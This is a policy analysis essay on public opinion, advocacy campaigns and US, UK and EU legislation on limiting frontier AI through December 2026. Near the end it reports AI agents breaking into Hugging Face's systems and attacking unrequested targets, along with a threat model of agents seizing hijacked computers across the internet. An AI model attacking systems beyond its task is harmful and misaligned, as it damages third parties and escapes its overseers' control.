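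The argument about China seems to be the most effective one against limits on AI. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, 83% of Americans supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) until people understood the risks better. But when asked to choose, only 49% preferred international coordination on AGI, while 41% preferred that the United States keep full control of its own AI. Republicans were the only group to favour national control. Other drawbacks mattered much less. Support for verifying that AI is safe stayed at 86% when Fathom added that this might slow innovation.

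The 83% and the 49% come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many people changed their minds over sovereignty. The gap is still a problem for supporters of a treaty, because a treaty would have to take away some national control to be worth signing.

Competition with China doesn't always lead people to oppose restraint. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that China would carry on if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement for that reason. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an early American experiment, tested several messages about an arms race with China. Most did little to change people's preferences, but one reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. This shows that a message about China can reduce support for an arms race, though not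 that it would lead people to accept a cap on civilian research.

### Putting a price on a trade-off

In a conjoint experiment, people see pairs of policies whose features vary at random and choose one policy from each pair. The randomization lets researchers work out how much each feature adds to a policy's appeal and compare the features.

Suppose a conjoint experiment on SB 27 varied the length of the deployment lag and whether China had adopted the same rule. If Chinese participation raised the chance that people chose a policy by 10 percentage points and each extra month of lag reduced it by 2 (both numbers are invented), people would accept about five more months of lag in return for China's participation. A legislator could learn much more from this tradeoff than from the share of people who say AI should slow down.

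The largest study of this kind, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is less specific. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. After reading a balanced account of the risks and benefits, participants considered policies for AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Each policy put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

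People chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first, roughly 56% to 44%. They also preferred government to companies and international to national rules, but only by about 3 points each. If the effects simply add up, people would choose a safety-first policy run by companies in one country over an innovation-first policy run by governments internationally, because the preference for safety is larger than the other two combined.

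These averages combine countries with different preferences. People in five countries preferred international rules, but Chinese participants preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. So neither of the two countries that a treaty on advanced AI would need most showed a clear preference for international rules. The preference for safety over innovation was also weaker in China, where it was not statistically significant.

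Participants who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly. But Lundgren and Tallberg randomized the policies, not the participants' fears, so this result doesn't show that a campaign could increase support for safety rules by making people more afraid. People who already distrust technology may be both more afraid and more in favour of rules. To test whether fear increases support, an experiment would have to change people's sense of risk and then measure their choices between policies.

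This study also used the word "innovation" without attaching a particular loss to it, and none of the policies restricted how powerful AI could become. The 12-point advantage shows which way most people lean, but it doesn't measure how much they would give up for a limit on AI's power.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Survey experiments usually take minutes, while deliberation gives people days to learn about a subject and discuss it with others who disagree. Its results may therefore better indicate what the public would accept after a long debate.

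EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how organisers in French-speaking Switzerland chose the assembly's members. They wrote to 7,000 people at random addresses. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing to spend four days on AI. The organisers then drew 40 of the 177 by a lottery weighted towards under-represented groups, so that the assembly would roughly match the population in age, sex, education and politics.

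The lottery corrected part of the bias among volunteers. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly. But a lottery can't select people who never replied, and those willing to spend two weekends discussing AI are probably more interested in it or more worried about it than other people are.

Members spent the first day learning about AI and agreeing on rules for discussion. By the end of the fourth day they had written 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, long-term research funding and labels for work made by humans. They thought AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up, and wanted to restrict its ability to make decisions on its own. But the five themes they chose were the role of the state, education, work, traceability and responsible practices, and none was about how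 powerful AI should become.

The assembly's members can't have overlooked the danger entirely, since 63% of the people in the earlier survey were very or extremely worried about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. Perhaps people in a small country with no leading AI company have little reason to propose a cap. The EPFL AI Center surveyed people before the assembly and then collected the members' proposals, so it didn't measure how far anyone's views moved.

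A deliberative poll is designed to measure how deliberation changes people's opinions, by asking them the same questions before and after and comparing them with a control group that doesn't take part. For Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated in October 2025, with control groups of 273 and 67. This design is much stronger than a survey of an audience. But the subject was Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about work, healthcare and housing, so even a large change of opinion would be weak evidence about support for limits on frontier AI.

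Deliberation doesn't necessarily make people want stricter rules. At a forum on AI agents described by Stanford University, participants liked the idea of using agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medicine and finance. In discussion they were open to those uses too, provided there were safeguards such as asking the user to approve each action. Similarly, support for a ban falls when pollsters offer mandatory standards as an alternative. People who have time to think of safeguards may see less need for a cap, unless experts persuade them that the safeguards wouldn't work on a much more capable system.

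AI could make deliberation cheap enough for far more people to take part, though it might then change their views less. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 people to help divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. Sometimes people joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other citizens, and sometimes an agent interviewed them and spoke on their behalf. Their views changed more when they took part themselves, which most preferred. In separate simulations, agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write at length or be less cooperative, so a minority advised on how to instruct its agents might get more than its share of influence.

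Anthis and colleagues also found that language models simulating participants agreed on general policy statements almost immediately. Lasting disagreements appeared only when they had to divide a fixed budget. This isn't evidence about the public, but the lesson probably applies to people too. Legislators would learn more from an assembly that has to decide how many months of delay to accept, and what to give up for them, than from one that endorses responsible AI.

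### What a campaign can rely on

Nobody knows how long any of these effects last, because researchers in the message tests never questioned the same people again. If a message raised support for a cap by 5 points and half the remaining effect wore off each month, less than a tenth of a point would be left after six months. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* draws on a deliberation experiment on other subjects that followed people for a year to see whether deliberation affected how they voted in the midterm elections. Campaigners for limits on AI need similar follow-ups, because legislators care about votes rather than survey answers given a minute after reading a headline.

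The experiments also left out an organised opponent who answers every argument for months, which is the most important part of a real campaign. Party loyalty may matter even more. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observed in March that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. If it becomes one, voters may take their view of a cap from their party's leaders, and results from 2024 and 2025 will be a poor guide.

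The best-supported claim about messages is that reading about catastrophic risk makes people think AI is more capable of catastrophe, without consistently reducing their concern about present harms. There is also good evidence that people prefer safety to innovation when they choose between general policies. The advice to lead with jobs and children is based on which messages people found most compelling, and the advice to describe a real incident is based on a few focus groups. Both are reasonable starting points, and a randomized test of either would be cheap compared with an advertising campaign.

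The evidence for advice about messengers is weaker still. In Fathom's survey, 71% trusted independent experts on AI and 37% trusted elected officials. This doesn't show that experts are more persuasive, because people may trust someone and still not change their minds. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to hear the same message from different speakers, which none of these studies did. A forum post, *Messages, frames and messengers*, says that people trying to explain AI safety to the public are "largely guessing", and calls for an organisation to do the research.

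The idea that worry about jobs or children will turn into support for a capability limit is also a guess. Trippenbach and colleagues expect everyday concerns to make AI a bigger political issue, and so create demand for rules that reduce larger risks. That could happen, but worried parents might be satisfied with a law on chatbots for children. None of the studies randomly assigned people to hear a case for a pause, a treaty or a cap and then measured whether they supported it.

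## What campaigns for limits have achieved

Campaigners have tried to turn public unease about AI into limits by collecting signatures from prominent people, briefing legislators in private and organising protests. By December 2026 these efforts had led to parliamentary debates, draft bills and a lot of publicity, but no law capping AI capabilities. Some of the debates, bills and publicity would probably have come without the campaigns.

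### Open letters

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). The request was narrower than its reputation suggests, because other AI research could continue and companies could keep selling products they had already released, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

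No leading company paused. Euronews (2023) reported that over the next six months Meta released Llama 2 and Anthropic released Claude 2. Musk announced a new AI company. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told The Guardian that he had not expected the letter to stop anyone. He thought many executives privately wanted a pause, but that "no company can pause alone". The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not agree to one, but none did. Fortune (2023) reported that BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, circulated a more optimistic letter that July and said a pause was unrealistic and "played into the hands of bad actors".

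The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) claims a different kind of success, crediting the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". Politicians did give the subject more attention that year, and Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in November. But ChatGPT had come out less than four months before the letter, and GPT-4 only the week before, so much of the conversation would probably have started anyway.

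On 22 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported FLI's next big statement. It went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". FLI released its poll on superhuman AI at the same time. More than 50,000 people signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on the subject. They included the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who had advised Donald Trump.

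The statement could attract such a wide alliance partly because it leaves so much open. It doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus, how much public support counts as buy-in, or which research companies would have to stop now. Hardin quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, as calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. People who never want superintelligence could sign alongside people who want better testing first, but legislators writing a bill would have to choose between those positions.

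Eleven months later, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The statement may have helped by showing them they would be in respectable company, but other events are more likely causes. Breese (2026) writes in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly, brought superintelligence to wide public attention. Reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada added to the pressure.

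FLI itself has moved beyond signatures. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI rules.

### Persuading legislators one at a time

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), thinks ignorance is the main obstacle. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, say that most politicians they meet have never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction, and that one honest conversation is often enough to persuade them. Like a sales team, ControlAI's staff contact every legislator, brief those who agree to meet, ask them to support a public statement, and then ask supporters to speak, table amendments or introduce bills.

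In Britain, ControlAI's campaign gained the support of 125 politicians between December 2024 and 5 May 2026, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Of these, 93 sat at Westminster and the rest in devolved legislatures. About three employees did the work, starting with no contacts. Roughly half of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed up, though politicians who agree to a meeting are probably easier to persuade than those who don't.

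lgonza belongs to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and concludes that the campaign is among the fastest in recent British political history. That depends on whom one counts. The table uses lgonza's figures but includes only members of the House of Commons, who made up about half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters.

| Campaign | Aim | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 |
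| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

On this measure ControlAI was as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge and the Big Ask. That is still a good result for three people campaigning on an unfamiliar subject. The People's Pledge began when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had at least 120 staff and asked MPs only to add their names to a parliamentary motion. But the Big Ask also got its law, which the government announced as a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs during the campaign.

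Letters from the public have done much less for ControlAI than meetings have. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that more than 30,000 people in Britain and America sent over 160,000 messages to their legislators. lgonza attributes only five to ten British signatures to the first 10,000 or so British emails. That is at least a thousand emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature.

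The signatures led to action in Parliament. ControlAI's supporters held two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 one supporter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, tabled an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and in September he introduced the British bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI helped draft the amendment and drew up the bill, so the evidence that it caused them is much stronger than the evidence that FLI caused the political interest of 2023. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) also found that politicians in London increasingly supported such recognition.

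More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, which probably settles the matter for now. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because copyright law and a lack of infrastructure already prevented anyone from building superintelligence in Britain. A lawyer quoted by Breese thinks Narayan overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without a licence, but this is not a ban on training.

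Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and to seek a global code on its benefits and risks. Campaigners could count this as progress towards an international agreement, although the code might not set any limits.

ControlAI has done best with people who don't control the government's programme. Official records for the five quarters to the end of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and roughly one with ControlAI. lgonza cautions that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and doesn't prove undue influence, but ministers do hear from the industry's side far more often.

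Some campaigners believe that between 100 and 1,000 people, mostly officials, ministers and their advisers, will determine how seriously governments take the danger from AI, and that many of them have never had a proper conversation about it. Briefing a thousand people takes far less effort than persuading an electorate. Repeated meetings matter too, because a busy official is unlikely to change course after half an hour with a stranger.

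But lack of awareness doesn't explain the British refusal very well. By September ministers had a draft law, a letter from 70 colleagues and weeks of news coverage in front of them. They may have doubted the danger, or believed in it but thought a British ban would achieve little while American companies carried on. More briefings could help with doubts about the danger, but would do less to resolve the concern about American companies unless legislators in Washington also changed their minds.

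ControlAI's work abroad is at an earlier stage. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 legislators in about half a year, and Parliament then held several hearings on AI risk. Three of the witnesses came from ControlAI, so the hearings are better evidence that the group can reach legislators than that legislators agree with it.

Miotti and colleagues estimate that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. Comparing political work with technical alignment requires estimates like these, but these ones rest on little evidence. A reader commenting on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* points to a footnote saying that they come "mostly" from "gut feeling". Taken at face value, they imply sharply diminishing returns. If the chance would otherwise be zero, the first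 $50 million a year adds ten percentage points and the next $450 million adds only twenty.

The estimates also assume that opposition to a ban will be weak, because almost nobody wants to die from superintelligence. That is true, but most opponents don't expect superintelligence to kill them. They expect to lose money or a military advantage under a ban, and they will fight it for the same reasons people fight other laws.

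### Marches, walkouts and planning boards

PauseAI UK wants a global pause under an international agency and spends about £100,000 a year. Before its organiser began working on it nearly full-time, the group had never drawn 50 people to a protest, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. In February 2026 it helped organise a march of about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI and other companies. Its largest rally so far, on 21 November, drew about 1,000 people according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), but only "hundreds" according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*.

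PauseAI UK says attendance at its marches has been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, growing from 1,000 people to a million would take nearly six years. The group hopes a march of that size will one day force a prime minister to negotiate, and it expects a serious AI accident to bring people out much sooner. If that happens, its present marches matter mainly because they build a list of organisers who could act quickly.

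PauseAI UK's most concrete result may be that Google DeepMind gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. DeepMind had not let the institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and in August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed PauseAI UK's letter criticising DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The early access came a couple of months later. The letter may have contributed, but so may press coverage, requests from the institute or plans the company already had. Early access lets the institute test models but does not limit what a company can build.

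American organisers have drawn on larger existing movements. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions founded Irreplaceable in August 2026, and on 20 October it held a walkout to demand a freeze on AI development. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, among the partners. Activists rallied in 50 cities and college campuses, but KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted only about two dozen outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Some of the partners have very large memberships, so an organisation's endorsement is evidently a poor guide to how many of its members will turn up.

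Opponents of data centres have a much better record of getting what they ask for. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks them, counted 142 activist groups in 24 American states and estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Opponents also did well in local votes in 2026. These groups benefit from being able to appeal to local bodies such as county boards, which can refuse a building permit but have no authority over a training run.

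A company refused in one county can build in the next, though, and most of the $64 billion was for projects that opponents had delayed, not stopped. Local opposition slows AI only if it makes computing power scarcer overall. Even then, a company could protect its research by giving it a larger share of the chips, leaving fewer for customers. Residents would get the quiet streets and cheaper electricity they wanted without slowing frontier research.

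### Whether radical tactics help

Most AI protests so far have been orderly. PauseAI UK commits to non-violence and a measured tone, while a smaller American group, Stop AI, has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Social scientists have tested the effects of such tactics in other movements.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about protests for causes such as animal rights and opposition to abortion. When protesters blocked a highway or vandalised property, participants identified less with them and supported their movement less. In five of the six experiments, participants also supported the cause itself less.

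A radical group can still help its more moderate allies. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderate group seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect, which suggests that calling for a permanent ban on AI would not be enough to make a compute cap look moderate.

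There is some evidence of the same effect outside the laboratory. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The researchers had no randomly chosen comparison group, so they could not rule out other explanations.

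None of these studies concerned AI, and the benefit to moderates depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for decades, but few people could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI or Stop the AI Race, so a badly judged blockade by one of them might damage all three.

### Allies with other worries

One placard outside OpenAI's office in October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Campaigners disagree about whether having allies like the person who held it makes a limit on AI capabilities more likely.

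Miotti and colleagues think a vague dislike of AI is not enough and sometimes does harm. A ban on superintelligence would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and they expect only people who understand the risk of extinction to accept that. They think everyone else will come under pressure to settle for half-measures. ControlAI therefore campaigns only on the risk of extinction.

PauseAI UK addresses a wider range of fears. It regards job losses and autonomous weapons as serious in themselves and as "a good stepping stone" to thinking about extinction. Half the people on its February march came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harm AI already does. PauseAI UK admits that it often has short-term reasons to water down its demands, and sees its name as a safeguard against doing so. Yet it has started campaigning for a law on liability for harm caused by AI, which it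 considers the most useful legislation Britain could realistically pass soon.

An example with invented numbers shows the attraction and the risk of a coalition whose members have different reasons for supporting a limit. Suppose 15% of legislators support a cap because they fear losing control of AI, 20% because of jobs and 20% because of electricity prices. Together they form a 55% majority. If companies then agree to pay for their own power plants, and this satisfies the third group, support falls to 35% and the cap fails. The industry can therefore defeat the cap by resolving whichever concern is easiest to address, without winning the argument about superintelligence.

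Parents have campaigned hard about what chatbots do to children, and in March 2026 FLI announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with it on harm from AI companion apps. They planned to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm. This could help families, and it gives FLI a powerful Republican contact, but it does not limit AI capabilities. In Britain, a parliamentary committee on human rights called for a comprehensive AI bill in the same month that Sobel proposed a ban, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). A government with little parliamentary time could pass such a bill instead of a ban and say it had dealt with AI.

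ControlAI's focus on extinction doesn't fully protect it from the same problem. In its *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI describes superintelligence as a threat to security but asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A disclosure law like California's SB 53 would arguably qualify. Far fewer people signed the September letter for a ban than had signed the statement by May, but the letter had been open for much less time.

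So an ally's motive may matter less than what the ally has agreed to. A union that joins because of jobs and publicly endorses a particular compute cap would find it awkward to accept a retraining fund instead, while a legislator who fears extinction but has endorsed only "regulation" can accept almost any measure without contradicting that endorsement. Campaigners who want broad support and a real limit probably need to write the limit first and then recruit allies who endorse it, even if fewer join.

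### Parties and company interests

Broad coalitions can also lean to one side politically. Unions and climate groups have members, mailing lists and experience of protest, so a mass campaign tends to start with them. Most of Irreplaceable's partners are on the left. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced the American bill to ban superintelligence with Greg Casar, a House Democrat. Six weeks before the midterms, Sanders said that candidates had "got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). That may raise the issue's profile among Democrats while giving Republicans a reason to oppose it.

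Signatures from the right have not yet changed this. Transformer described the 2025 statement as further evidence of concern on the religious right, but also reported that the White House science adviser had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. Bannon and Moore may influence Republican voters, but neither is a member of Congress.

Relying on one party is risky even when that party is in power. The Conservative Environment Network had recruited more than 130 British MPs before the 2024 election and had 49 after it. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, so heavy losses for one party would do less damage. Private briefings make it easier to win support across parties, because a Conservative can accept one without joining a protest with Extinction Rebellion.

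Opponents also say that warnings about superintelligence serve the companies building it. Some argue that frightening claims advertise a product's power, and some that large companies want expensive rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

The first version fits badly with how companies talk to politicians. Miotti and colleagues complain that AI executives play down extinction and prefer to discuss milder risks, and cite a remark by Anthropic's head of growth that the company adjusts its communications to seem "softer". The second version is a fair objection to some licensing schemes, but not to a cap like SB 27's, which applies only to the largest developers. A leading company could still gain if a slowdown protected its position.

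Officials who hear warnings from AI company insiders sometimes ask whether they are hype. Campaigners can't easily avoid this suspicion, because insiders are often their best witnesses. Irreplaceable advertises its walkout with a quotation from someone who puts the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss as hype, because he had given up his job to make it.

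## The record of AI legislation from 2024 to December 2026

No legislature in the United States or Europe capped AI capabilities between 2024 and December 2026, but several passed weaker laws. The concessions their sponsors made are better evidence of how tractable political limits are than polls or petitions, because companies spent money to change the text and someone with the power to refuse had to decide.

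### California tries twice

In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

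Like AB 1, SB 1047 was a conditional limit, because it would have required companies to keep dangerous models off the market.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Critics said it would burden start-ups and make developers of open models responsible for how others used them. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. In August Wiener dropped a proposed regulatory agency, the criminal penalties for lying to it, and much of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes like these, wrote afterward that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

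California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. He wrote that a smaller model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This can't be the whole explanation, because SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also singles out models by the amount of computation used to train them. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it had not done so for more than forty years, so Newsom's veto was enough to kill the bill.

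SB 1047 and SB 53 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this record, because they had the same sponsor, governor and compute threshold. SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement and the ban on risky releases, and its audit requirement was removed in the legislature. Its maximum fine is also lower. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which would have been about $10 million or more for any model covered. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The large developers it covers each have annual revenue above $500 million, so a maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

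Newsom had also asked a group of academics for advice after vetoing SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, and SB 53 largely followed it. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and the rest of the industry opposed it less strongly than it had opposed the earlier one.

### New York repeats the pattern

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. In that version, a large developer could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

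Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, but only after its sponsors agreed to amend it. The amended law follows SB 53 closely. It drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. In some respects it is stricter than California's law. Companies must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A new office inside New York's financial regulator will oversee the companies. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

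In both states, the maximum fine fell by about nine-tenths and the state lost the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. The requirements to publish a safety plan and report incidents survived in both. Disclosure may be a first step toward stronger rules, and AB 1, the California bill to bring back outside evaluators, fits that reading. But disclosure may also be the most that companies will tolerate, and these two cases are consistent with either explanation.

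### The fight over state laws

Opponents of state AI rules have also tried to block most of them at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have kept states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money so that it could pass with the budget by a simple majority. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to preserve her state's protections for children and musicians, agreed to a compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

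That vote did not show overwhelming support for limits on AI, because the Senate was not voting on any limit. Some senators were concerned about children online, and others about states' rights. Once the provision had clearly lost, its own supporters, including Cruz, had little reason to keep defending it.

Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December. President Donald Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed RAISE about a week later. In 2026 the White House turned back to Congress with a framework that would pre-empt state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026),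 an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals. The bipartisan three-year draft that Congress was considering by December is narrower.

Federal pre-emption of state AI laws has failed so far for much the same reason as federal limits on AI. Either would have to pass Congress, where many people can block a bill. The obstacles that make a national cap so hard to pass have therefore also helped state AI laws survive.

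### Delay in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is much broader than any American law. It also shows that opponents can weaken a law after it passes without repealing it. Its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. EU legislators accepted the delay in 2026. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, but businesses and the US government had also been pressing for relief.

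The delay did not change the part of the act that matters most for advanced AI. Since August 2025, developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and secure their models. These duties apply to a small number of companies, many of which had already promised similar measures. They may be easier to defend than the high-risk rules, which would have applied to thousands of ordinary businesses and given many employers a reason to object.

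### Licensing without a licensing law

The strongest American action against AI models in this period came from the executive branch. In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

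In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to clear up the confusion. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the meeting produced a new, unpublished voluntary framework, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. Companies that haven't seen the framework can't easily comply with it, and the public can't tell whether the government is applying it evenly.

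These events suggest that American politics can move fast enough to restrain AI. One department forced two of the most advanced models off the market without a vote. But the restriction lasted only nineteen days and did not stop companies from training new models. It also depended on officials whose aims could change. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman". That doesn't prove that the June action was politically motivated, but secrecy makes the possibility hard to rule out.

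### Three weeks in September

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The same month, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to build the means to control the pace of AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Neither event produced a bill. The political crisis began in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, and other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI expressed similar fears.

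The companies' leaders also began to shift towards supporting limits. OpenAI's chief scientist said that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes a post in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements. He wanted common tests, independent assessment, clear rules on reporting incidents and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement.

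On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons why he changed his mind. First, since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a large group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and some had sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

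His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
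3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

A company can take only the first step alone. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei asked the US government for a waiver to allow the second. Even unanimous support from the companies would therefore not have been enough.

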